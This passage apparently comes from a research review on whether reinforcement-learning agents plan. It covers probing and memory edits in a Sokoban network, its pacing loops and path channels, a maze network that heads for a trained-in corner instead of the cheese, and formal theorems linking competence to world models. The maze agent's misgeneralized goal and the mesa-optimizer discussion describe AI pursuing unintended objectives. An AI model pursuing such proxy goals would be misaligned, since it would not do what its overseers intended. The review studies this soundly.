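Probes given the network's memory did far better than probes given only the board. Adding the memory of the eight neighbouring squares to a probe's input hardly helped. The network therefore stores what will happen on a square mainly in that square's own part of the memory.

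The probes' predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, form connected paths, most of which lead from boxes to targets. During the first few steps of a level, paths grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, often several at once. In one example, a path first follows an obvious but blocked route, then changes to a longer one that works. In another, the network changes the target it plans to use for a box. These examples suggest that the network evaluates its plans, but the researchers selected the examples by eye.

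They also measured how the plans change over time by making the agent stand still for five steps in each of 1,000 episodes. This gave the network 15 extra passes through its layers. The probes' predictions became steadily more accurate over those passes, although the board stayed the same. If the network simply matched each board to a stored response, the extra passes should have made little difference.

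The same pattern appeared during training. Bush and colleagues saved the agent every million steps for the first 50 million. The more accurately a probe could read the plan from a saved version, the more additional medium levels that version solved when given five steps of thinking time.

### Changing the plan

To test whether the network uses the plan in its memory to choose its moves, Bush and colleagues edited that memory. Each probe has a list of 32 weights for each answer, which describes the pattern of activity that the probe associates with that answer. Adding this pattern to a square's memory should make the network treat the answer as part of its plan:

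$$g' = g + w_k.$$

Here *g* is the memory for the square and $w_k$ is the pattern for answer *k*.

The researchers designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They then added "never" to squares on the short route and an arrow to start the agent or a box along the long route. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route. In the control, they added random patterns of similar strength.

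| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random pattern | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random pattern | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The edits gave only the start of the long route, so the network had to fill in the rest. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the probes find a complete new path in the memory a few steps after the edit. The network therefore uses its plans to choose moves, at least in these levels. However, the levels were simple, and there were only 25 designs of each type, rotated and reflected to make 200. The random patterns also show that disturbing the network can be enough to send the agent the long way round.

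In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran a tougher test on standard hard levels, using a DRC(3,3) they had trained for two billion steps. Their probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. They made the smallest change to the network's memory that would give the probe's output a chosen strength, rather than adding a fixed pattern.

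When the researchers edited one square of the agent's memory to make it push a box in a particular new direction, they succeeded 49% of the time. In many of the failures, the requested push would have ruined the level. The success rate rose to 82.5% when they counted an edit as successful if any of the three alternative directions worked. The failures on ruinous pushes could mean that the network checks where a push leads. But the researchers point out that the rest of the memory still contained the old plan, which may have overridden the edit.

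Edits to the agent's own path changed its next move only 7% of the time, or 21% by the more generous count. The network seems to plan mainly in terms of where the boxes will go.

### Pacing to gain time

Taufeeque and colleagues also examined why thinking time helps. With six extra steps at the start, their agent solved 4.7% more medium levels, but beyond 16 steps the benefit shrank slightly. In levels that the agent could solve only with the extra steps, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have them. The extra time appears to let the agent plan far enough ahead to detect that a tempting first push is a mistake.

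The agent sometimes gives itself this time by walking in a small loop without touching a box, even though each step lowers its score by 0.1 points. The researchers recorded 13,702 of these loops in medium levels, most of them starting within the first five steps. An agent might also walk in loops because it doesn't know what to do, so they tested whether the loops serve a purpose.

At the start of a loop, the agent's plan was worse than at comparable moments in other episodes, with an F1 score of 51% against 68%. The plan then improved by 0.96 points per step, compared with 0.60 at other times. Giving the agent six steps of thinking time removed about three quarters of the early loops. When the researchers made the agent stand still for as many steps as a loop had taken, it made the same moves as before for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.

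The researchers also trained new agents with an extra action, standing still, which carried a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller the penalty, the more the agents stood still instead of walking in loops, while the total time they spent on the two stayed roughly constant. Most of the loops therefore seem to give the network time to compute, though some are probably accidents. Training never rewarded pausing directly, but pausing helped the agent score higher because one early mistake can lose it the 10 points for finishing a level.

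### How the network extends a path

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of how the same network builds its plans. Each of the three layers has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one number per square. The researchers inspected all 96 channels by hand and found that many can be read without a probe. For example, a high number in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will move right. They classed 59 channels as carrying the paths of boxes, the agent or both. The other 37 mostly hold short-term information, such as the next move, or have no clear meaning.

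To check this division, they stopped channels from carrying information from one step to the next. Doing this to the 59 path channels reduced the solve rate on medium levels by 58%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Blocking 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced it by 41%, so the larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

To build a path, the network first recognises boxes and targets and places short pieces of path next to them. Its weights then copy each piece one square further in the same direction, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. If a box and a target are ten squares apart in a straight corridor and each piece grows by one square per round, the pieces meet after five rounds. A path growing from only one end would need ten.

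Other weights let a path turn, but they are weaker, so a path usually continues straight until something stops it. Walls produce negative numbers that block paths. The same weights that extend a path also carry these negative numbers back along it, so a path that reaches a dead end weakens and an alternative can grow. In one level, the researchers changed the negative numbers at a wall to positive ones, and the network drew its path straight through the wall.

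When a box has two possible routes, both can be active at the same time. The channels for different directions suppress each other on the same square, so a slightly stronger route soon suppresses the other. Removing the connections between two of these channels left both routes active. A separate set of channels stores moves for later, so the network can plan to push one box right across a square and then push another down across it.

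This account also explains why the agent failed on some larger boards. In their earlier paper, the researchers had replaced the network's final layers, which only accept a 10×10 board, so that it could play on larger ones. It solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger in both dimensions, but failed on long zigzag corridors on boards of 16×16 or more, however much computation it was allowed. If paths fade as they get longer, strengthening the weights that extend them should help. Multiplying those weights by 1.2 let the agent solve zigzags on boards up to 25×25, and a factor of 1.4 let it solve a 40×40 level. The researchers found the same kinds of weights in four other networks that they trained separately.

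### Does the Sokoban network search?

In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't explicitly search by generating several plans and picking the one with the highest value. They had found no record of each plan's value, and the levels where thinking time helped weren't the ones where A\*, a standard search algorithm, has to examine the most positions.

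In the 2025 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues go much further and say they have found a mesa-optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues' term for a trained network that is itself an optimizer. They interpret the numbers in the path channels as rough values, because targets strengthen a path, obstacles weaken it, and the network selects the stronger path.

But these numbers don't reflect the length of a path, although every step reduces the agent's reward. The agent usually takes shorter paths because their two ends meet sooner, and the researchers could use this to make it take the longer of two paths. So the preference for short paths comes from how paths grow, rather than from a score that the network compares.

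The network meets Bush and colleagues' definition of planning because it forms sequences of future moves, rejects those that run into obstacles and acts on the rest. It is less clear whether the network meets Hubinger and colleagues' stricter condition, which is that it searches for plans that score well on an objective represented inside it. It also relies on heuristics as it plans, such as continuing straight until something is in the way. The 2025 account is incomplete, since 21 channels have no clear meaning, and it explains less well how the network chooses the order in which to move four boxes than how it finds a route for one.

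### A maze network with a habit

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained to show goal misgeneralization, the failure also seen in CoinRun when the coin moves. The network trained on 100,000 Procgen mazes for 200 million steps, with the cheese always in the 5×5 squares at the top right. It has 15 convolutional layers and about 3.5 million weights. It sees the whole maze at every step but has no memory.

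When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top right corner. To find out what decides this, the researchers collected about 5,200 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and the corner separate at some point, which they call the decision square. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so always predicting "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time. A simple statistical model using three distances was right 82.4% of the time:

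- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese.

The agent was less likely to go for the cheese when any of these was larger. The distance from the cheese to the corner mattered most, since leaving it out reduced the model's accuracy to 75.9%. Leaving out either of the others lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

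Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing cheese nearby attracts the agent, even when walls make the walk long. If the agent were planning the shortest route to the cheese, its behavior would depend on the number of steps rather than the straight-line distance. The evidence is moderate, because the two measures are strongly correlated. In twelve similar networks trained with other cheese regions, straight-line distance had no effect in three and a slight effect in the opposite direction in one.

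### Moving the cheese inside the network

About halfway through the network there are 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid. Mini and colleagues found 11 that are active where the cheese is. In 200 mazes, they replaced the activity of these channels with activity recorded in a different maze. This changed the agent's most likely action at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore carry mainly the position of the cheese, along with some other information.

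When the researchers raised just one value in one of the cheese channels, out of 32,768 values in total, the agent also often walked to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked best for places near the path from the start to the top right corner.

To measure the effect, they took the unique direct path to each square and multiplied the probabilities of the correct action at every step. They then took the *n*th root, where *n* is the number of steps, so that long and short paths could be compared:

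$$P_{path} = \sqrt[n]{\pi(a_0 \mid s_0)\,\pi(a_1 \mid s_1)\cdots\pi(a_{n-1} \mid s_{n-1})}.$$

In 13×13 mazes, this score averaged 0.647 when the researchers edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. At a score of 0.647, the agent has about a 1 in 6,000 chance (0.647²⁰) of taking every step of a 20-step path correctly, though it can still arrive after a detour. Moving the actual cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must also track the cheese in ways that the researchers didn't find.

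The researchers also recorded the network's activity in a maze with and without cheese, and subtracted the difference from its activity while the agent was walking. The agent then mostly behaved as if the cheese weren't there. Adding the difference didn't make it seek cheese more. A similar edit, based on a maze with an open path to the far top right, drew the agent towards that corner, but reversing the edit didn't drive it away. With both edits applied, the agent could ignore the cheese and head for the corner. This suggests that the network handles the two attractions at least partly separately.

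### Heuristics, a route computation or both?

The statistics and the edits both suggest that the agent has at least two learned attractions, and that these are context-dependent heuristics, since the layout of the maze affects which one the agent follows. But attraction to a place isn't enough to reach it, because the right corridor may first lead away from it.

Some results suggest that the network also computes something about routes. In two mazes with the same straight-line distances, the agent was far less likely to go for the cheese when the walk to it was longer. When an edit to a cheese channel changed the agent's destination, the agent still followed corridors to get there, so at least part of its route-finding must work for more than one destination.

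This route-finding need not involve planning. The mazes have no loops, so only one direct path connects any two squares. A network could find it by repeatedly closing off dead ends until only the path between the agent and its goal remained. This would compute a route without comparing possible futures. The network has only 15 layers, so it could complete only a limited number of these rounds at each step. It could also rely on heuristics that usually work.

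Mini and colleagues looked for goals rather than routes, so their results don't decide between these possibilities. Researchers could train probes to predict which squares the agent will cross, as Bush and colleagues did, then edit the activations those probes read. They could also block the usual corridor far from the agent and open a different one. If the agent changed direction at the first junction, its choice would depend on the whole route, not only on nearby walls.

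### What differs between the cases

| | Sokoban networks | Maze network |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Push four boxes without an irreversible mistake | Reach one object; a wrong turn costs only time |
| Memory between moves | Yes | No |
| Training levels | 900,000, with boxes and targets in varied places | 100,000, with cheese always near one corner |
| What researchers looked for | Future moves | The position of the goal |
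| Main tests | Editing planned moves, blocking channels, adding thinking time | Editing the cheese's position, predicting choices from distances |

Since the cases differ in every row, they can't show which feature leads to planning. Irreversible mistakes give the Sokoban agent a strong reason to plan before it pushes a box, and memory lets it continue planning over several moves. But an agent may not need memory to form a plan. Bush et al. and Taufeeque et al. (2024) both report signs of plans in a Sokoban network without memory, although such a network has to rebuild its plan at every step.

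The number of levels probably doesn't explain the difference either. As in CoinRun, more levels wouldn't have helped the maze network while the cheese stayed in the same region, whereas Sokoban's levels vary the positions of the targets. That variation explains why the Sokoban agent pursues the right goal, but not why it plans. An agent could learn to head for the correct object in every maze and still find its way there using heuristics instead of planning.

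### What does not carry over to XLand or AdA

The Sokoban studies show that ordinary reinforcement learning on generated levels can produce a network that plans, even without a built-in planner. They don't establish how often this happens. The XLand and AdA tasks also differ from Sokoban in important ways.

The Sokoban network sees the whole board, and its memory has a matching position for every square, so a researcher can read its plan using a probe with 160 weights. The XLand agent and AdA see a small first-person image, so no fixed part of their memory has to correspond to a particular location. If they form plans, a researcher would first have to work out what to look for.

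Size is another obstacle. The researchers inspected every channel in a Sokoban network with about 1.3 million weights, while AdA's main agent has 353 million.

The rules of Sokoban also never change, so training could build them into the weights that extend a path. AdA often has to discover a task's rules while it plays. To plan with them, it would need to predict what will happen from rules held in its memory. The Sokoban network gives no evidence that training produces this ability.

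Training in XLand may also give an agent less reason to plan. The XLand agent could get out of every region in its training worlds, and AdA's tasks reset after each trial, so a mistake rarely does as much harm as a misplaced box in Sokoban. We also can't infer much about an agent trained on hundreds of thousands of different goals from one maze network's attraction to a corner.

The thinking-time test would be easier to apply to XLand than the probes. An experimenter could pause a task at the start, show the agent the same image for several steps, and compare its score with and without the pause. The tasks would need to allow early mistakes that the agent can't undo, because otherwise even an agent that plans might gain nothing from the extra time.

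## What formal results say about general competence and world models

Finding plans inside a network takes a lot of work, even for a small Sokoban agent. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) instead asked what an agent must know if it is good enough at a wide enough range of goals. They proved that anyone who can give such an agent goals and watch its choices can work out approximately how its environment responds to actions. They define a world model as an estimate of these response probabilities with limited error, whatever form it takes inside the agent.

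The result challenges the idea that agents can become general without learning a world model. The best-known defence of this idea came from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who proposed in 1991 that the world is its own best model.

### Environments, goals and the regret bound

The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions, in which the agent sees the whole state. The probability $P_{ss'}(a)$ that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′* never changes, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The last condition excludes Sokoban, because a box pushed into a corner cannot be moved out.

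A simple goal is to reach a set of states or actions now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can form a sequence, and an "or" can join several sequences. A maintenance robot might have to either carry out several repairs in order or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence.

The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal ψ up to depth *n*, it must satisfy

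$$P(\text{agent achieves } \psi) \ge (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi} P(\pi \text{ achieves } \psi).$$

If the best policy would achieve a goal 80% of the time and δ is 0.25, the agent must achieve it at least 60% of the time. If the agent never achieves even one goal that is achievable, δ must be 1, and the condition then guarantees nothing. The theorem also assumes that the agent always makes the same choice in the same circumstances.

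### Recovering one probability from the agent's choices

Suppose a robot can push a sticky door, which opens with probability 0.3, and an experimenter wants to discover that number. The robot can always close the door and try again. The experimenter gives it a goal with two options:

- turn left, then push the closed door ten times and have it open at most *k* times
- turn right, then push the closed door ten times and have it open more than *k* times.

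The turn doesn't affect the door and only reveals which option the robot has chosen. Since the robot can't influence how often the door opens, it does best to choose the more likely option.

| *k* | Chance of at most *k* openings | Chance of more than *k* | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% | 97.2% | Right |
| 1 | 14.9% | 85.1% | Right |
| 2 | 38.3% | 61.7% | Right |
| 3 | 65.0% | 35.0% | Left |
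| 4 | 85.0% | 15.0% | Left |

A perfect robot switches from right to left at *k* = 3. Dividing 3 by the ten attempts gives an estimate of 0.3. The estimate matches the true probability exactly only by luck, because the robot would switch at the same point for any probability from 0.26 to 0.35. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole model.

With a less competent robot, the switching point is less certain. With δ = 0.4, the robot may choose any option that is at least 60% as likely to succeed as the better one. It may therefore turn left at *k* = 2, where left has a 38.3% chance of success and the alternative has 61.7%, but not at *k* = 1. By *k* = 3 it has to turn left, so the estimate is 0.2 or 0.3.

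### How competence and goal length affect the error

For a transition with probability *p* and a goal with *N* attempts, the error of the estimate $\hat{p}$ is at most

$$|\hat{p} - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N(1-\delta)}}.$$

Such a goal has depth 2*N* + 1, because it contains the first move plus a push and a result for each attempt. For the door and a perfect robot, the bound is about 0.14 with 10 attempts and 0.05 with 100. Longer goals can make up for lower competence. An agent that achieves a tenth of the best possible success rate has the same bound with 1,000 attempts as a perfect agent with 100.

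The bound is loose for rare events. If an accident has a probability of 0.001, a perfect agent's choices with 100 attempts determine that probability only to within about 0.003, three times the probability itself. An agent can therefore satisfy the condition without knowing that the accident is possible.

An agent's choices reveal even less when its goals concern only the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can pursue all such goals perfectly without its choices putting any limit on a transition probability. The robot pushes the door if pushing opens it 90% of the time and kicking 80%, but it would also push if the figures were 20% and 10%. It only needs to know which action is more likely to work, not how likely either is.

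The researchers tested the recovery procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, using agents trained on 500 to 10,000 random steps. With goals of depth up to 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least trained agents to 0.034 for the most trained. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee didn't apply, but the procedure still worked when average regret was low. These agents were built to learn an explicit model and plan with it, so the experiment doesn't test whether agents without a built-in model acquire one.

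### Whether XLand and AdA meet the conditions

XLand's percentile scores are relative to other agents, so they don't bound regret. An agent that always fails at one achievable goal in twenty can still have an excellent 10th-percentile score, but its δ is 1. The XLand agent failed in this way when the goal was to lead another player to a chosen floor. Minimax regret training is meant to minimize worst-case regret, but it doesn't establish a bound in practice.

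The goals are also too short and too simple. An XLand goal describes a situation rather than a sequence of events. AdA may have to trigger up to four rules before it can reach its goal, which we might count as a depth of five. At that depth, the theorem would only bound a probability of 0.5 between about 0.15 and 0.85. The goals in the proof count how often something happens, and neither generator can express such goals.

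The theorem is also hard to apply to AdA because the rules of its environments are hidden. The regret bound compares an agent with the best policy for its environment, and AdA can't match that policy until it has discovered the rules. If a version of the theorem did apply, it would describe what AdA knows after exploring, and much of that knowledge would be in its memory rather than its weights.

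XLand varies goals more than the way its world works, and this affects what an agent has to learn. Richens and colleagues compare their theorem with an earlier one, by Richens and Everitt, about agents that adapt to changes in the environment. Suppose pulling a lever lights a lamp and opens a door at the same moment. An agent with a new goal only needs to know that both will happen. If someone unplugs the lamp, the agent also needs to know whether the light caused the door to open. Adapting to new environments therefore requires causal knowledge that adapting to new goals doesn't.

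### Extensions and objections

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and see only part of the state. For these agents, δ has to be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin for its first move can always get at least half of the best possible success rate, so its choices needn't reveal anything.

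Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for agents that don't act at random. The experimenter can ask the robot to choose between a run of openings and a run of failures. With the sticky door, a perfect robot chooses three failures in a row (34%) over one opening (30%), but one opening over four failures in a row (24%). From these two choices, the experimenter can infer that the door's probability of opening is between about 0.27 and 0.32.

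Cifuentes points out some odd consequences of the extension. After an informed first choice, the agent can pursue the proof's goals by moving at random, because it has unlimited time. Even an agent that can't tell any states apart would need to know the probabilities, because the goals refer to those states. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it might not need this knowledge. A penalty for taking longer might also make the theorem false. XLand and AdA tasks have time limits, so the extension doesn't show what those agents must know.

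Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object to the regret bound itself. They prove that for any imperfect agent whose choices depend only on the current state and the goal, and for any δ below 1, some sufficiently deep goal violates the bound. Small shortfalls can compound. An agent with 99% of the best possible chance at each of 100 independent steps has only 37% of the best chance overall. One therefore can't assume that an agent keeps the same δ while its goals grow longer and the recovered model becomes more accurate.

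The theorem still holds for goals of limited depth despite the objection. Richens and colleagues note that their proof requires the bound to hold only for a small family of goals, not for every goal up to a given depth. Their experiment suggests that low average regret may be enough in practice, at least in a simple environment.

Lu and colleagues propose certifying one transition at a time, with goals whose best success rate depends only on that transition. If *n* measures the length of these goals and δ is below one half, the error is at most

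$$\frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)} + \frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,p(1-p).$$

For the door, with *n* = 10 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.08. Longer goals shrink only the first term, so some uncertainty remains unless the agent is perfect. The basic version of the algorithm takes the true probability as an input and checks whether the agent's choices agree with it, so it can test an agent in a simulator with known probabilities but can't discover unknown ones.

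### Two levers and a Bayes-optimal agent

Mikulik and colleagues found that AdA's kind of training can produce nearly ideal behaviour in small problems. In one of their problems, the agent gets 20 pulls on two levers, each with its own unknown chance of paying out. Suppose lever A has paid once in two pulls and lever B is untried. If every chance of paying out was equally likely at the start, the best estimate for both levers is one half, but B is the better choice because the agent can learn more from it. If only two pulls remained, starting with B would win 1.08 times on average, compared with 1.05 for starting with A.

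Since a problem can have several optimal policies, Mikulik and colleagues compared rewards rather than individual choices between the trained networks and the Bayes-optimal agent in this task. To compare their memories, they gave both the same pulls and results. The Bayes-optimal agent only needs to record how often each lever has won and lost, and a separate network could recover this record from a trained network's memory.

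Translating the record back into the trained network's memory was less reliable. Win-loss-win and loss-win-win on the same lever produce the same record in the ideal agent, but the trained network may store them differently. If it does, the record doesn't determine the network's memory state.

In the lever tasks, the match between memory states was often about as good before training as after. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that an untrained network with memory gives almost every history its own pattern of activity, so another network can learn to read the counts from that pattern. Being able to extract information from an agent's memory is therefore not evidence that the agent uses it.

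The rewards also don't show which method an agent uses. A program could play perfectly by working through every possible sequence of remaining pulls, or by looking up a number for each lever, its Gittins index, and pulling the lever with the higher one. The ideal agent in these experiments used indices that the researchers had calculated in advance, so it didn't look ahead while playing, and a network could match it without looking ahead either.

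Training doesn't always produce a Bayes-optimal agent. Mikulik and colleagues expect it to do so only when the network can represent the optimal policy and training reaches it. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) describes changes to training that produce agents that are sensitive to risk or that act differently when they recognise they lack knowledge.

### Having a world model, planning with it and pursuing an objective

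Someone who knew the sticky door's probability could list the robot's best first move for each value of *k* and give the robot that list. An experimenter could then recover the probability of 0.3 from the robot's choices, even though the robot would only be looking up answers. Training could also produce such a list. The theorem shows that a sufficiently competent agent's choices contain predictive information, but it doesn't show that the agent uses that information to compare possible futures.

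Richens and colleagues state this limit themselves, although the title of the conference version, *General agents need world models*, could suggest a stronger result. The term "world model" is also confusing because, according to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), people use it so broadly that even a policy can count as implicitly containing one. Richens and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires a world model to predict the effects of actions. They reject the older good regulator theorem as evidence for world models because, under that theorem, even a policy that takes the same action in every state would count as having one.

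Even experiments that reveal planning, such as the edits to the Sokoban agent's memory, may not show the objective the agent uses to judge its plans. The theorem doesn't help, because it assumes that the agent pursues the goals it receives. A robot that always turned right because it was drawn to open doors would give an estimate of 1 for the sticky door, but it would also violate the regret bound, so the theorem wouldn't apply.

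*What Environment Properties Select Agents For World-Modeling?*, an essay on agency, treats an internal goal, a world model and a way of running that model during a search as separate requirements. *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* describes a theorem that would connect behaviour to these internal parts by showing that a system that steers distant parts of the world into a small range of states very likely contains a world model and a search process. John Wentworth's work on the foundations of agency aims at this theorem, but he had not proved it when the essay appeared. A proof would need to explain why such a system is unlikely to be a very large list of responses.
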